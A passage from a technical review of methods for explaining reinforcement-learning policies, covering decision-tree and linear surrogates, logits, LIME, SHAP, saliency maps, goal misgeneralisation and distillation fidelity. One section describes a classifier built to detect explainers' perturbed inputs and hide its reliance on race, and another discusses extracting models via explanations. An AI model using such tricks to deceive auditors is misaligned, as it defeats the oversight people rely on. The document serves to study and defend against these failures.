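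The VIPER paper also describes an artificial environment in which the surrogate that agrees with the policy more often earns less reward. The first surrogate disagrees with the policy in a share of its states that shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer, yet it earns no reward because its rare mistake comes at the decisive moment. The second disagrees in a fixed share of its states and earns within one point of the maximum. Ordinary cloning would select the first, while VIPER's weighting favours the second. The second is the better choice for someone who needs a working controller, but someone who wants to predict the policy's next move might reasonably choose the first.

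VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed perfectly on three tasks: Atari Pong (with the positions of the ball and paddles as input instead of pixels), a simplified Pong, and balancing a pole on a cart. They were about a tenth of the size of DAgger's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) later showed, by comparing them with directly optimised trees, that VIPER's trees fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance.

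Verification works because a tree cuts the state space into regions and takes one fixed action in each. In the simplified Pong, the ball's motion also follows a linear formula within each region, so Bastani and colleagues could write "the ball starts in the upper half and fails to return there within 40 steps" as a set of linear inequalities. A solver searches for a starting state that satisfies them all, and if none exists, the tree never loses. The solver found one such state, and lengthening the paddle slightly removed the problem. A computer can run this check even on a tree of several hundred nodes, which would be tedious for a person to read.

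The proof applies only to the tree. The original network might lose from a position where the tree wins, and the solver's result couldn't show this. That isn't a problem for Bastani and colleagues, because they intend to use the tree as the controller, but it would be a serious flaw in a safety argument for the network.

### Reward, agreement and readability

Later work has widened the range of surrogates, but it still judges them mainly by reward and size. Dispoto and colleagues use linear policies, whose weights a person can inspect directly. They train the surrogate to increase

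$$\mathbb E_s\Big[\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\Big]-\eta\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)^2$$

where the advantage $A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$ measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual choice. The left-hand term rewards good actions, the right-hand term penalises differences from the policy, and $\eta$ sets the balance.

They tested the method on a pendulum task with 100 actions, many of which had the same effect, using three to ten recorded episodes and six random seeds. With imitation alone, the linear policy earned close to the original's reward. Adding the advantage term raised the average reward and reduced its spread. They attribute the gain to information in the advantage about which actions are equivalent. A surrogate fitted with this information need not match the policy's choice among equivalent actions, so its reward may rise while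 its agreement with the policy falls. On a version of Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, small errors did little harm and imitation alone was enough.

Dispoto and colleagues' trading experiment shows how easily a finding about a surrogate can be presented as a finding about the original agent. The agent, built from ensembles of decision trees rather than a neural network, traded an asset using many market features. Two features dominated the linear surrogate, and together they gave a simple rule. It bought when traders were bidding for more units at the best price than were offered for sale, and sold in the opposite case. Dispoto and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned this rule, but most of the agent's features had substantial importance scores in the agent itself. The rule may capture most of the profitable behaviour, but the experiment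 doesn't establish that the agent used it.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) builds a surrogate from many linear functions. Each function belongs to a reference point in the state space, and each state uses the function of its nearest point. To decide where to add points, the method looks for states where the surrogate's action has a low value according to the critic, a second network that learned to estimate Q-values while the policy was training. The critic isn't part of the policy, so an investigator with black-box access wouldn't normally have it.

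In the preprint *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points that name an action. Their best-performing method removes the branches the tree uses least, runs the smaller tree, and keeps the cut if the reward stays above a set minimum. The table gives average rewards before pruning for some of the tasks in both papers.

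| Work | Task | Policy's reward | Surrogate's reward | Surrogate's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deproost and colleagues | Mountain Car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 6 linear functions |
| Deproost and colleagues | Lunar Lander, continuous | 161.8 | 154.8 | 56 linear functions |
| Deproost and colleagues | Bipedal Walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 117 linear functions |
| Ringer and Tokic | Lunar Lander | 149 | 233 | at most 1,024 leaves |
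| Ringer and Tokic | Half Cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | at most 1,024 leaves |
| Ringer and Tokic | Walker2d | 3,917 | 1,815 | at most 1,024 leaves |

Simple surrogates nearly match the policy on easy tasks but fall well behind on walking robots. Kohler and colleagues also found that their surrogates almost always matched the policy on simple control tasks, but on average fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. Some of their readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 input numbers, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

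The Lunar Lander tree earned 233 points against the network's 149, which Ringer and Tokic suggest may be because the network had overfitted. If both ran under the same conditions, the tree must act differently from the network in states that affect the score, so it describes the network inaccurately there even though it is a better replacement. None of these four recent papers reports how often its surrogates chose the policy's action, so their results can't show how well a surrogate predicts the policy.

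Pruning can widen the gap between the tree and the network. Ringer and Tokic accept a cut if it preserves the reward, regardless of what the network would have done in the affected states. A tree's rarely used branches describe rare situations, which may be what an auditor most wants to know about. On the continuous Lunar Lander, their tree earned 90% of the network's reward with 1,024 leaves, 52% with 121 and 78% with 32. The rewards varied so much between episodes that the dip and recovery may be partly noise.

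Readability is the least well measured of the three. Ringer and Tokic count a tree's leaves. Kohler and colleagues translate every surrogate into plain Python with each calculation written out, then measure the program's size and the time it takes to make one decision. Neither group tested readability with people. Program size and decision time can rank surrogates differently, because a large tree follows only one path per decision, while a small neural network does all its calculations every time but may fit in a shorter program.

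A surrogate made of simple parts can still be hard to read. Deproost and colleagues found a three-part policy for Mountain Car that a person can follow: the car first pushes left to gain height, then accelerates downhill, and past a certain point applies full force to the right. But their Lunar Lander surrogate, with 56 linear functions of eight inputs, contains about 1,450 numbers, and the one for Bipedal Walker about 14,500. Using the critic made the surrogates much smaller than placing the points at random, which needed 152 linear functions for a similar reward on Lunar Lander. Still, Deproost and colleagues concede that the boundaries between the regions may be too complex to give any insight.

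### Does a written explanation describe the agent or the tree?

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) use DAgger to fit a decision tree to an agent's behaviour. The current state's path through the tree is a list of tests, such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble". They give a language model this path, a description of the game and a few worked examples, and the model writes an explanation of the agent's move.

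Their main test is a search-and-rescue game in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Each agent followed a script, so Zhang and colleagues knew whether its strategy was to explore every room before helping anyone ("search"), help as soon as possible ("rescue"), or walk a fixed route. GPT-4 explained a move and then predicted the agent's next one, using either the tree path, a sample of the agent's recorded states and actions, or only the current state and action.

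| Agent's strategy | Situation | Tree path | Sample of records | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Goal more than one step away | 95% | 60% | 65% |
| Search | Goal one step away | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| Search | Move fits both search and rescue | 90% | 5% | 30% |
| Rescue | Goal more than one step away | 80% | 65% | 55% |
| Rescue | Goal one step away | 40% | 75% | 65% |
| Rescue | Move fits both search and rescue | 85% | 80% | 80% |
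| Fixed route | All | 40% | 65% | 35% |

The search and rescue figures rest on only 20 states each, but the large differences are informative. When a move fitted both strategies, GPT-4 tended to attribute it to the rescue strategy. This made it more accurate for rescuing agents and less accurate for searching ones, unless the tree path corrected the error. The path helped less when a rescuing agent was about to reach its goal, because it contained only the tests relevant to the current move, not the information the agent would need next.

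On the fixed route, GPT-4 identified the strategy more often with the tree path than with the sample of records (80% of the time against 5%), but it predicted fewer of the next moves (40% against 65%). With the records, it apparently predicted moves by noticing that the agent kept going north and south.

The tree's advantage over the sample doesn't show that the tree contained information missing from the behaviour data. DAgger could query the agent repeatedly while building the tree, whereas the sample contained only the records that fitted in GPT-4's prompt. The tree also condensed the results of those queries into a short list of tests, so it gave GPT-4 input that drew on more data and was easier to interpret.

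In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 29 participants watched an agent, predicted its next move, read an explanation and predicted again. They predicted correctly more often with explanations based on the tree path than with no explanation, with explanations based on sampled records, or with the bare list of tests. The three odds ratios are 14.2, 18.1 and 4.0, but they are matched to different comparisons in the main text and the appendix, so only the direction of each effect is reliable. The study found no significant difference between the tree-path explanations and those written by a human expert, although a study this small could easily miss one.

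Participants couldn't reliably spot false statements in the explanations, and they showed no significant preference for the tree-based explanations over those based on sampled records. In interviews, some said they had liked explanations that didn't fit the agent's strategy because another agent might have acted for those reasons.

The language model explains the tree. Its prompt describes the listed features as the ones the agent chose to look at, but they are the ones the tree tested. The trees chose the agent's action in 83% to 100% of states in the rescue game, 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI, another grid game. Zhang and colleagues produce an explanation only when the tree and the agent choose the same action. This removes the visible errors but leaves about a quarter of BabyAI's states unexplained, and two systems can still take the same action after checking different things. The scripts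 made it possible to verify the agent's broad strategy, but a trained network would have no script to check against.

### Explaining a policy or replacing it

Rudin's objection to surrogates applies to all these methods. A surrogate that matched the policy perfectly would compute the same function, so there would be no reason to keep the policy. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the policy 90% of the time, one explanation in ten describes a decision the policy didn't make, and a reader who can't tell which ones are wrong has little reason to trust the rest. Rudin recommends using readable models instead, and disputes the common assumption that they must perform worse.

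Zhang and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees their explanations match the agent's real decision process, but argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People predict other people, and their pets, with mental models that are wrong in detail. This is a fair defence when the purpose is to anticipate ordinary behaviour and mistakes matter little. It is much weaker when someone wants to know whether an agent will do something harmful in a situation the records don't contain.

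A stronger reply is to let the surrogate replace the policy, as Bastani and colleagues intended. The network is then used only to train the tree, so it doesn't matter whether the tree computes its actions as the network did. This is close to Rudin's own recommendation, since a readable model makes the decisions. People still disagree about whether copying a network is the best way to get such a model. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the copied tree performs poorly if a tree can't approximate the network well, and it proposes learning the tree policy by other means.

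A surrogate can replace the network only if it earns enough reward. The evidence that it does is good for Pong and Mountain Car but poor for walking robots, where Ringer and Tokic's tree for Walker2d earned less than half of the network's reward. If the network has to stay in use, Rudin's objection still applies, because the readable surrogate isn't the system making the decisions.

Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* that rules for every small action soon become too complex to read. In one version of their system, readable rules instead choose among broad skills, such as shooting an enemy or surfacing for oxygen in Seaquest, and a neural network carries out each skill. Because the rules are part of the policy, they explain why the submarine is surfacing without a surrogate. They don't explain why it swerves left on the way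 up, because a neural network controls that movement.

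## What do action logits and local surrogates already show?

An investigator can learn a good deal about a decision from the policy's action scores, without training a surrogate. A few more queries to the policy then show which parts of the state the decision depends on. An explanation drawn from the policy's internals adds something only if it improves on what both the scores and the queries reveal.

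### Reading the final scores

Suppose the robot's logits for north, east, south and west are again 2, 1, 0 and 0. The margin between the top logit, north, and the runner-up, east, is 1, so north is about 2.7 times as likely as east. The entropy of the four probabilities is about 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so the robot is far from certain to go north. Anyone who has these logits would learn nothing from the explanation "it prefers north, but east is a close second". With logits of 9, 1, 0 and 0, the top move and the runner-up stay the same, but the margin is 8 and the entropy falls below 0.01 bits.

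A margin's meaning depends on what the network's outputs represent. If the policy samples its moves, the margin gives the odds between two actions. A Q-learning agent's outputs are Q-values, and it normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. A margin of 1 is then a difference of one point in expected reward, and the entropy doesn't measure how often the agent will take a different action.

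In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) use the action with the lowest Q-value in each state to work out what an agent avoids. One of their rules for a Pac-Man agent is that it avoids going north when a wall is in the way. Records of chosen moves would show that the agent went elsewhere, but not that north had the lowest Q-value.

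The investigator can find out what a decision depends on by changing one feature and querying the policy again. If moving the charger down a row changes the logits to 1.5, 2, 0 and 0, north goes from leading east by 1 to trailing it by 0.5. The investigator could make this comparison from the action probabilities alone, because they determine the differences between logits.

Many saliency maps come from the same calculation, which alters some pixels and records how much the logits change (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019, *Exploratory Not Explanatory*). But changing one feature at a time can miss the effects of combinations. For example, the robot might stop whenever at least one of two warning lights is on. If both are on, switching off either light alone may leave the logits unchanged.

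### The logit lens

The logit lens sounds like another way to read the final scores, but it reads activations from partway through the network. Most language models are built from layers that each add to a running list of numbers, and a final matrix turns the last version of that list into logits. The lens applies the final matrix early:

$$z^{(\ell)}=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the list after layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the final matrix, and "norm" is the rescaling the model applies just before applying $W_U$. The formula gives the logits the model would produce if it skipped the layers after $\ell$, so at the last layer it gives the model's real logits.

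The lens requires white-box access, and it can distinguish models whose outputs are identical. Suppose two models answer "yes" to the same input with the same final logits. In one, "yes" has the highest logit from the fifth layer onwards, while in the other "no" leads until the last few layers. Only a test can show whether this difference helps anyone predict the models' answers to other inputs.

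An unclear reading from an earlier layer is hard to interpret because training fits the final matrix to the last layer's activations. The earlier layer may hold the same information in a form that the matrix can't decode. The lens also needs layers of matching size, so it can't be applied directly to many game-playing networks, whose layers differ in size.

### A linear policy with ten features

A small example shows when a gradient tells an investigator more than the outputs do. Suppose a policy chooses between left and right, always takes the higher-scoring action, and has a logit difference that is a weighted sum of ten features with no constant term:

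$$z_{\text{left}}(s)-z_{\text{right}}(s)=w\cdot s=w_1s_1+w_2s_2+\dots+w_{10}s_{10}$$

The gradient of this difference is $w$ in every state, so one gradient gives the whole policy. Ten logit queries are also enough. The investigator can set each feature to 1 in turn, with the others at 0, and read off its weight. Any ten linearly independent states, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, also work because they give ten equations that determine the ten weights.

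Chosen actions reveal much less, because each shows only whether $w\cdot s$ is positive or negative. An investigator who can choose the states can still narrow down the direction of $w$ efficiently. They start with one state where the policy goes left and another where it goes right, query the midpoint, and keep halving the interval that contains the switch. Twenty queries locate the switching point, where $w\cdot s=0$, to within about a millionth of the original distance. Nine linearly independent switching points fix the direction of $w$ up to sign, so about 180 queries are enough for a very close estimate.

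The investigator cannot learn the length of $w$ from these queries, however many they make, because $w$ and $2w$ always produce the same actions. The length would affect behaviour if the policy sampled its actions, but then the investigator could estimate the probabilities, and so the length, by querying the same state many times.

| What the investigator has | What it reveals about $w$ |
|---|---|
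| One gradient of the logit difference | All ten weights |
| Logits in ten linearly independent states | All ten weights |
| Logits in any number of states where two features are always equal | At most the sum of those two weights, plus the other eight |
| Chosen actions in any number of states | A range of possible directions, but not the length |

A gradient explanation therefore reveals more about the policy than behaviour cloning from chosen actions, but adds nothing once we have enough logit queries. What counts as enough depends on which states are queried as well as how many, as the third row shows. If the first two features are the positions of the key and the door, and these are equal in every recorded state, even ten thousand recorded logits can't show how the policy divides its weight between them. A gradient can show this, and so can a single logit query in a state where the positions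 differ, provided the investigator already knows the other weights.

### Reconstructing larger networks

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* extends this comparison to networks with one hidden layer. With $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden units, the network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{h}w_i\max(A_i\cdot x,\,0)$$

Each hidden unit outputs zero on one side of a plane and rises linearly on the other. The planes divide the input space into cells, and the gradient is constant within each cell. The algorithm uses binary search along a random line to find where the gradient changes. Crossing the plane of unit $i$ changes the gradient by $w_iA_i or its negative, which reveals that unit's weights up to their sign. Once $h$ searches have found all the units, $2h$ queries for the network's numerical output determine the signs.

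The algorithm recovers the function exactly with probability at least $1-\delta$, using $O(h\log(h/\delta))$ queries, regardless of how many inputs the network has. The proof assumes the investigator receives exact gradients and outputs, and that the hidden units' weight vectors $A_i$ are linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden units than inputs. The proof doesn't apply to deeper networks, which include most of the policies people want to explain.

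The same paper also gives a version that doesn't query gradients. It shifts one input slightly, divides the change in output by the size of the shift, and repeats this for each input. If all the shifted points stay in the same cell, the result is the exact gradient. This version needs $O(dh\log(h/\delta))$ queries. The network has $dh+h$ weights and each output is one number, so any method that uses only outputs needs on the order of $dh$ queries. A method that queries gradients needs fewer because each gradient contains $d$ numbers, but for these networks the gradients contain nothing that an investigator couldn't work out from outputs.

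The paper's experiments copied image classifiers of various sizes, using either outputs alone or outputs with gradients:

| Classifier | Images | Advantage of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Handwritten digits | 1,000 times fewer queries |
| Small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 10 queries instead of 1,000 |
| Small convolutional network | Colour photographs | 100 queries instead of 10,000 |
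| VGG11 and ResNet-18 | Colour photographs | 10 times fewer queries |

The advantage shrank as the networks became more complex, and it almost disappeared when a ResNet-18 had to copy a VGG11, which has a different design. The experiments scored each copy by how often it labelled images correctly, not by how often it agreed with the original. A copy could therefore improve its score by learning the task.

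Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies in which attackers use explanations to copy models or extract private data. They define an explanation's contribution as the attack's result with the explanation minus its result without it, given the same background knowledge and number of queries. They find that many studies added explanations but also changed something else, such as the query strategy or the copy's architecture. In one of the better-controlled comparisons, adding feature-importance maps to the predictions raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 on colour photographs. Matching the number of queries can still favour explanations, because an answer that includes a gradient contains many more numbers than an answer without one.

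### How LIME explains one decision

A gradient describes the policy at a single point. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, describes it over a neighbourhood and needs only outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for classifiers, and it works on a policy if we treat each action as a class. The procedure has five steps:

1. Describe the state $s$ with features that a person can read, such as whether the charger is to the north.
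2. Perturb those features at random to produce many new states $z$.
3. Query the policy for $f(z)$, its probability of taking the action in question.
4. Give each new state a weight that falls with its distance from $s$.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted answers, using at most $K$ features.

The explanation is the model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_z k_s(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad k_s(z)=e^{-D(s,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

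where $z'$ is the readable description of $z$, $D$ measures distance, and the kernel width $\sigma$ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The penalty $\Omega(g)$ is infinite for any model with more than $K$ non-zero weights. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a standard method for fitting models with few features, and then finds their weights by least squares.

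LIME with $K=10$, applied to the logit difference of the ten-feature policy, recovers $w$ from any sample that includes ten linearly independent states, because the sample contains the ten logit queries that the investigator could have made directly. LIME's linear model, like any surrogate, adds no information to the queries it was fitted to.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. That word appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier had learned a shortcut that would fail on other text, and its accuracy on held-out posts did not reveal this.

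Tappler and colleagues use LIME on policies to help find rules that predict an agent's actions. They apply it to a selection of the agent's recorded decisions and add up each feature's importance for each action. A rule-learning program then searches the records for rules, favouring features with high LIME importance. One rule for the Pac-Man agent is to go north if there is food to the north, a particular ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks the way north or west.

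### Choosing the neighbourhood

LIME's explanation depends on which states it samples. Suppose a robot's logits for stopping and continuing are equal unless it is within two metres of some stairs, where the stopping logit is higher by 5 for every metre the robot is inside that zone. The robot is three metres from the stairs. If LIME samples only distances within half a metre of the robot's own, it gives the distance to the stairs a weight of zero. If it samples evenly from zero to six metres and weights all the samples equally, it gives a weight of about −1.3 per metre. Each weight correctly describes the neighbourhood LIME sampled, but the two would leave a reader with opposite impressions of whether the stairs matter. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the kernel width is especially hard to set when there are many features.

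LIME usually perturbs features without regard to how they depend on one another. In the key-and-door game, it would generate states with the key and the door apart, which could show which one the policy follows. It can also generate states that the game could never produce, such as a character inside a wall, and the policy's outputs there may be irrelevant to its ordinary behaviour.

Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, argue that arbitrary perturbation wastes the explanation's limited capacity on unnecessary states. Their method runs the policy forward many times in a simulator from the current state and groups the runs into a tree of likely future actions with their probabilities. The tree suits a person who must approve an agent's plan. Sampling reachable states gives better evidence about what the policy is likely to do next, while sampling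 unusual states can separate causes that occur together in ordinary play, such as the key and the door.

A related method, SHAP, credits each feature with its average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies SHAP to game-playing policies. When a feature is hidden, it averages over states that the policy visits and that match the visible features, which avoids impossible states. For one Ms. Pac-Man agent, the SHAP values were negligible because the agent took the same action throughout its recorded episodes, leaving no variation to explain. Qian and colleagues also fit decision trees and linear models to their policies' recorded actions, without using the SHAP values. The fidelity of these surrogates therefore isn't evidence that the SHAP values are right.

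### Unstable and misleading explanations

LIME samples at random, so two runs on the same state can give different explanations unless the user fixes the random seed (*Green LIME*, 2025). Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) tested its stability by producing ten explanations for each of 100 images and comparing how they ranked the ten most important patches. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, LIME scored 0.889 and two modified versions scored 0.852 and 0.723. LIME was therefore fairly stable on these images, but this may not hold for policies with other kinds of input. Explanations can also change with small differences in the input or the model, and *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) observes that the reader can't tell what caused a given change.

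Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, list 13 earlier variants of LIME and add one that replaces the linear model with a small tree-shaped network. They report higher fidelity on several tabular datasets. However, they measure fidelity on perturbed samples, which may differ greatly from real inputs, so a high score shows only that the surrogate matches the model on those samples.

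Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited that difference. They built a classifier around a detector trained to tell real records from perturbed ones. The classifier sent real records to a model that decided entirely from a sensitive feature, such as race, and perturbed records to a model that used only a harmless feature. They tested such classifiers on data about criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants, and report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP didn't flag the sensitive feature as important.

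Drawing more samples wouldn't have helped, because the explanations described the classifier's behaviour on perturbed records, where that behaviour was deceptive. On real defendants, the classifier's decisions matched race exactly, so even a one-question decision tree fitted to those decisions would have found the rule.

Carmichael and Scheirer's reply, *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022), also relies on real data. Their method compares the model's answer on each perturbed record with its answers on the most similar real records the auditor has collected. A large disagreement suggests that the model treats the perturbed record differently from real ones. They report that this detected the deception and revealed the hidden features. They also review defences that make perturbed records more realistic, one of which needs an expert to write constraints by hand. *SHLIME*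 (2025) addresses the same attack.

### Testing what a saliency map suggests

A saliency map can also mislead when no one intends to deceive. Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about game-playing agents based on saliency maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with any further experiment.

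They then tested three such explanations on agents trained to play the Atari games Breakout and Amidar. They used versions of the games that let them move objects or change the score directly, so the altered screens were still valid game images. Ordinary saliency methods edit the pixels instead, which can produce images unlike any in the network's training data.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and a popular explanation holds that agents learn to aim at tunnels through the wall of bricks. The tunnel was bright on the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, the tunnel should stay bright when they moved the bricks sideways. But its brightness varied with its position, even when they moved the ball and paddle too. They measured only the saliency map after the change, not whether the agent still aimed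 at the tunnel, so the result weakens the map as evidence for the explanation but doesn't show that the explanation is false.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the score in four ways, including fixing it and replacing it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward, so the maps had highlighted something that mattered. But the score was almost equally bright whether the agent went on to play well or badly, so the maps gave little indication of how the agent used it.

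The third explanation, that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, came from observers' impression that close enemies were brighter. Over 1,000 recorded frames, brightness correlated only weakly with distance, with coefficients from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, the correlations lay between −0.06 and 0.04, and none was statistically significant.

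Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring but not for explaining. They tested one type of agent on two games and say their choice of agent was arbitrary, so their results don't show how often such explanations fail. In each test, they put the policy in a new state and recorded its outputs or reward. An investigator could do this without a map, and the maps served only to suggest which states to try.

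Tappler and colleagues also test their rules in altered situations. They take a rule, such as the one for going north, use the game's symmetry to write matching rules for other directions, and force the agent to obey them while it plays. If the agent's reward rises, it must have been acting differently from the rules in some of those situations, so it had learned the behaviour in one direction but not fully in another. They report such weaknesses in eleven environments, covering Pac-Man and simulated driving. A surrogate fitted only to the original rule's situations could match the policy there and still miss these weaknesses.

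## Can two policies act alike for different reasons?

Two policies can agree on every recorded state and still differ elsewhere. In the grid example, the records cover only eight of 600 states. Each of the other 592 allows four actions, so $4^{592}$ deterministic policies fit the records perfectly. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. Most of these policies are absurd, and training would be very unlikely to produce them, but the records alone don't exclude them. To rule them out, an investigator has to assume something about what networks tend to learn, and in the key-and-door game even sensible assumptions didn't decide between two rules.

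Two policies with the same recorded behaviour can still differ in three ways. They may act differently in new states. They may act alike in every possible state but compute their actions differently. Or one may have a capacity that its recorded behaviour never shows, such as a language that a model has learned but no longer uses.

### The driver and the brake light

Behaviour cloning can produce a surrogate that predicts the policy well from the wrong feature. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine imagine two surrogates trained on the same driver's records. Both see the road, but only one sees the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That surrogate learns to brake when the light is on, which fits the records almost perfectly. On the road it fails, and drives worse than the surrogate that can't see the dashboard, because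 the light comes on only after the car has braked.

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the policy's previous action to the state in five tasks: Mountain Car, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and three Atari games, where the action appeared as a small number on the screen. They trained one group of surrogates on these states and a control group with the same architecture and records but without the previous action. Both groups reached near-zero error on held-out records. When the surrogates acted on their own, those given the previous action either needed many more records to earn the same reward as the controls or never earned it. In Pong, they predicted the held-out records better than the controls did but played worse.

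The same pattern appeared in an earlier driving simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which no feature had been deliberately added. A surrogate given the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them, but the former drove about half as far and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

Reward is usually a poor guide to fidelity, but here the architecture and the records were the same, so the drop in reward must come from the extra feature. Someone who inspected the surrogate to learn why the driver brakes would wrongly conclude that the driver watches a light on the dashboard. Held-out records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the light and the braking coincide in them too.

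More records of the same kind may not help either. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes the same confusion in models that learn a reward function from people's preferences between pairs of robot trajectories, even when the models are trained on many preferences. *GABRIL* (2025) still treats the problem as common in behaviour cloning, and reduces it by training surrogates to attend to the parts of the image that people look at.

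### Running past the coin

A policy may have learned something other than what its training records suggest. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game that rewards the player for reaching a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

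Going to the coin and going right require the same actions throughout the training levels. A surrogate that had learned to seek the coin could therefore perfectly match the recorded actions of an agent that had learned to go right, but it would mispredict the agent once the coin was moved.

Other games gave similar results. An agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze was later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned its reward by opening chests with the keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

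Langosco and colleagues distinguish an agent that pursues the wrong goal from one that breaks down. They compare the probability of a trajectory if the policy is pursuing some goal with its probability if the policy is an arbitrary rule. In a small grid-world, a policy that went to the goal's old location had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed, while one that got stuck when its starting position changed had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible as environments get larger.

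More varied training reduces the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to collect it. But an agent trained to find cheese in a maze kept heading for the usual corner unless the cheese could appear in quite a large region during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports better results from training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, although this didn't always find the ideal policy.

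### How closely do students match their teachers?

A surrogate can also fail to match a policy on familiar inputs. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the action is choosing a label. Researchers call the original network the teacher and the surrogate the student.

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, trained student networks to copy teachers with the same architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. On handwritten digits, with enough examples, a small student agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. On colour photographs in 100 classes, a larger student agreed on fewer than 80%, even with synthetic images added to the training set. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best student reached 86% agreement.

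The records might have been too few to identify the teacher's function, or training might have failed to find weights that fitted them. To find out, Stanton and colleagues measured agreement on the very images used for distillation. One student agreed with its teacher on 79% of these after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000. They then started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones:

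$$\theta_{\text{student}}=\lambda\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.25 or less, training settled on a poor solution, but at 0.375 the student reached nearly 100% agreement. The main obstacle was therefore finding suitable weights, so low fidelity doesn't by itself show that the behaviour data lack information.

High fidelity is ambiguous too, because accurate models agree with one another whether or not one copied the other. A 95% accurate model agrees with a 55% accurate model on at most 60% of inputs, but with a 75% accurate model on at least 70%. To control for this, Stanton and colleagues distilled other students in the same way from a different teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. Much of the apparent copying therefore came from two networks learning the same task.

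Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, built a study of 4,189 models around this kind of control. They compared distilled students with two other groups. One group trained without the teacher, from the same initial weights but with the data in a different order. The other was distilled using equal probabilities for every label instead of the teacher's probabilities. The table gives the share of test items on which each kind of model disagreed with one teacher.

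| Task | Trained without the teacher | Distilled | Distilled from equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | 4.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 15.3% | 15.1% | 19.0% |
| The same photographs, teacher trained on altered images | 19.6% | 13.6% | 19.5% |
| Spoken commands | 14.4% | 11.4% | 12.5% |

The distilled figures come from training that relied mostly on the teacher, and the figures in the last column come from training that relied mostly on the correct labels. Distillation brought the student much closer to the teacher only in the bottom two rows. In all four rows, the most accurate model had learned from equal probabilities, so an increase in accuracy doesn't show that the student learned anything from the teacher.

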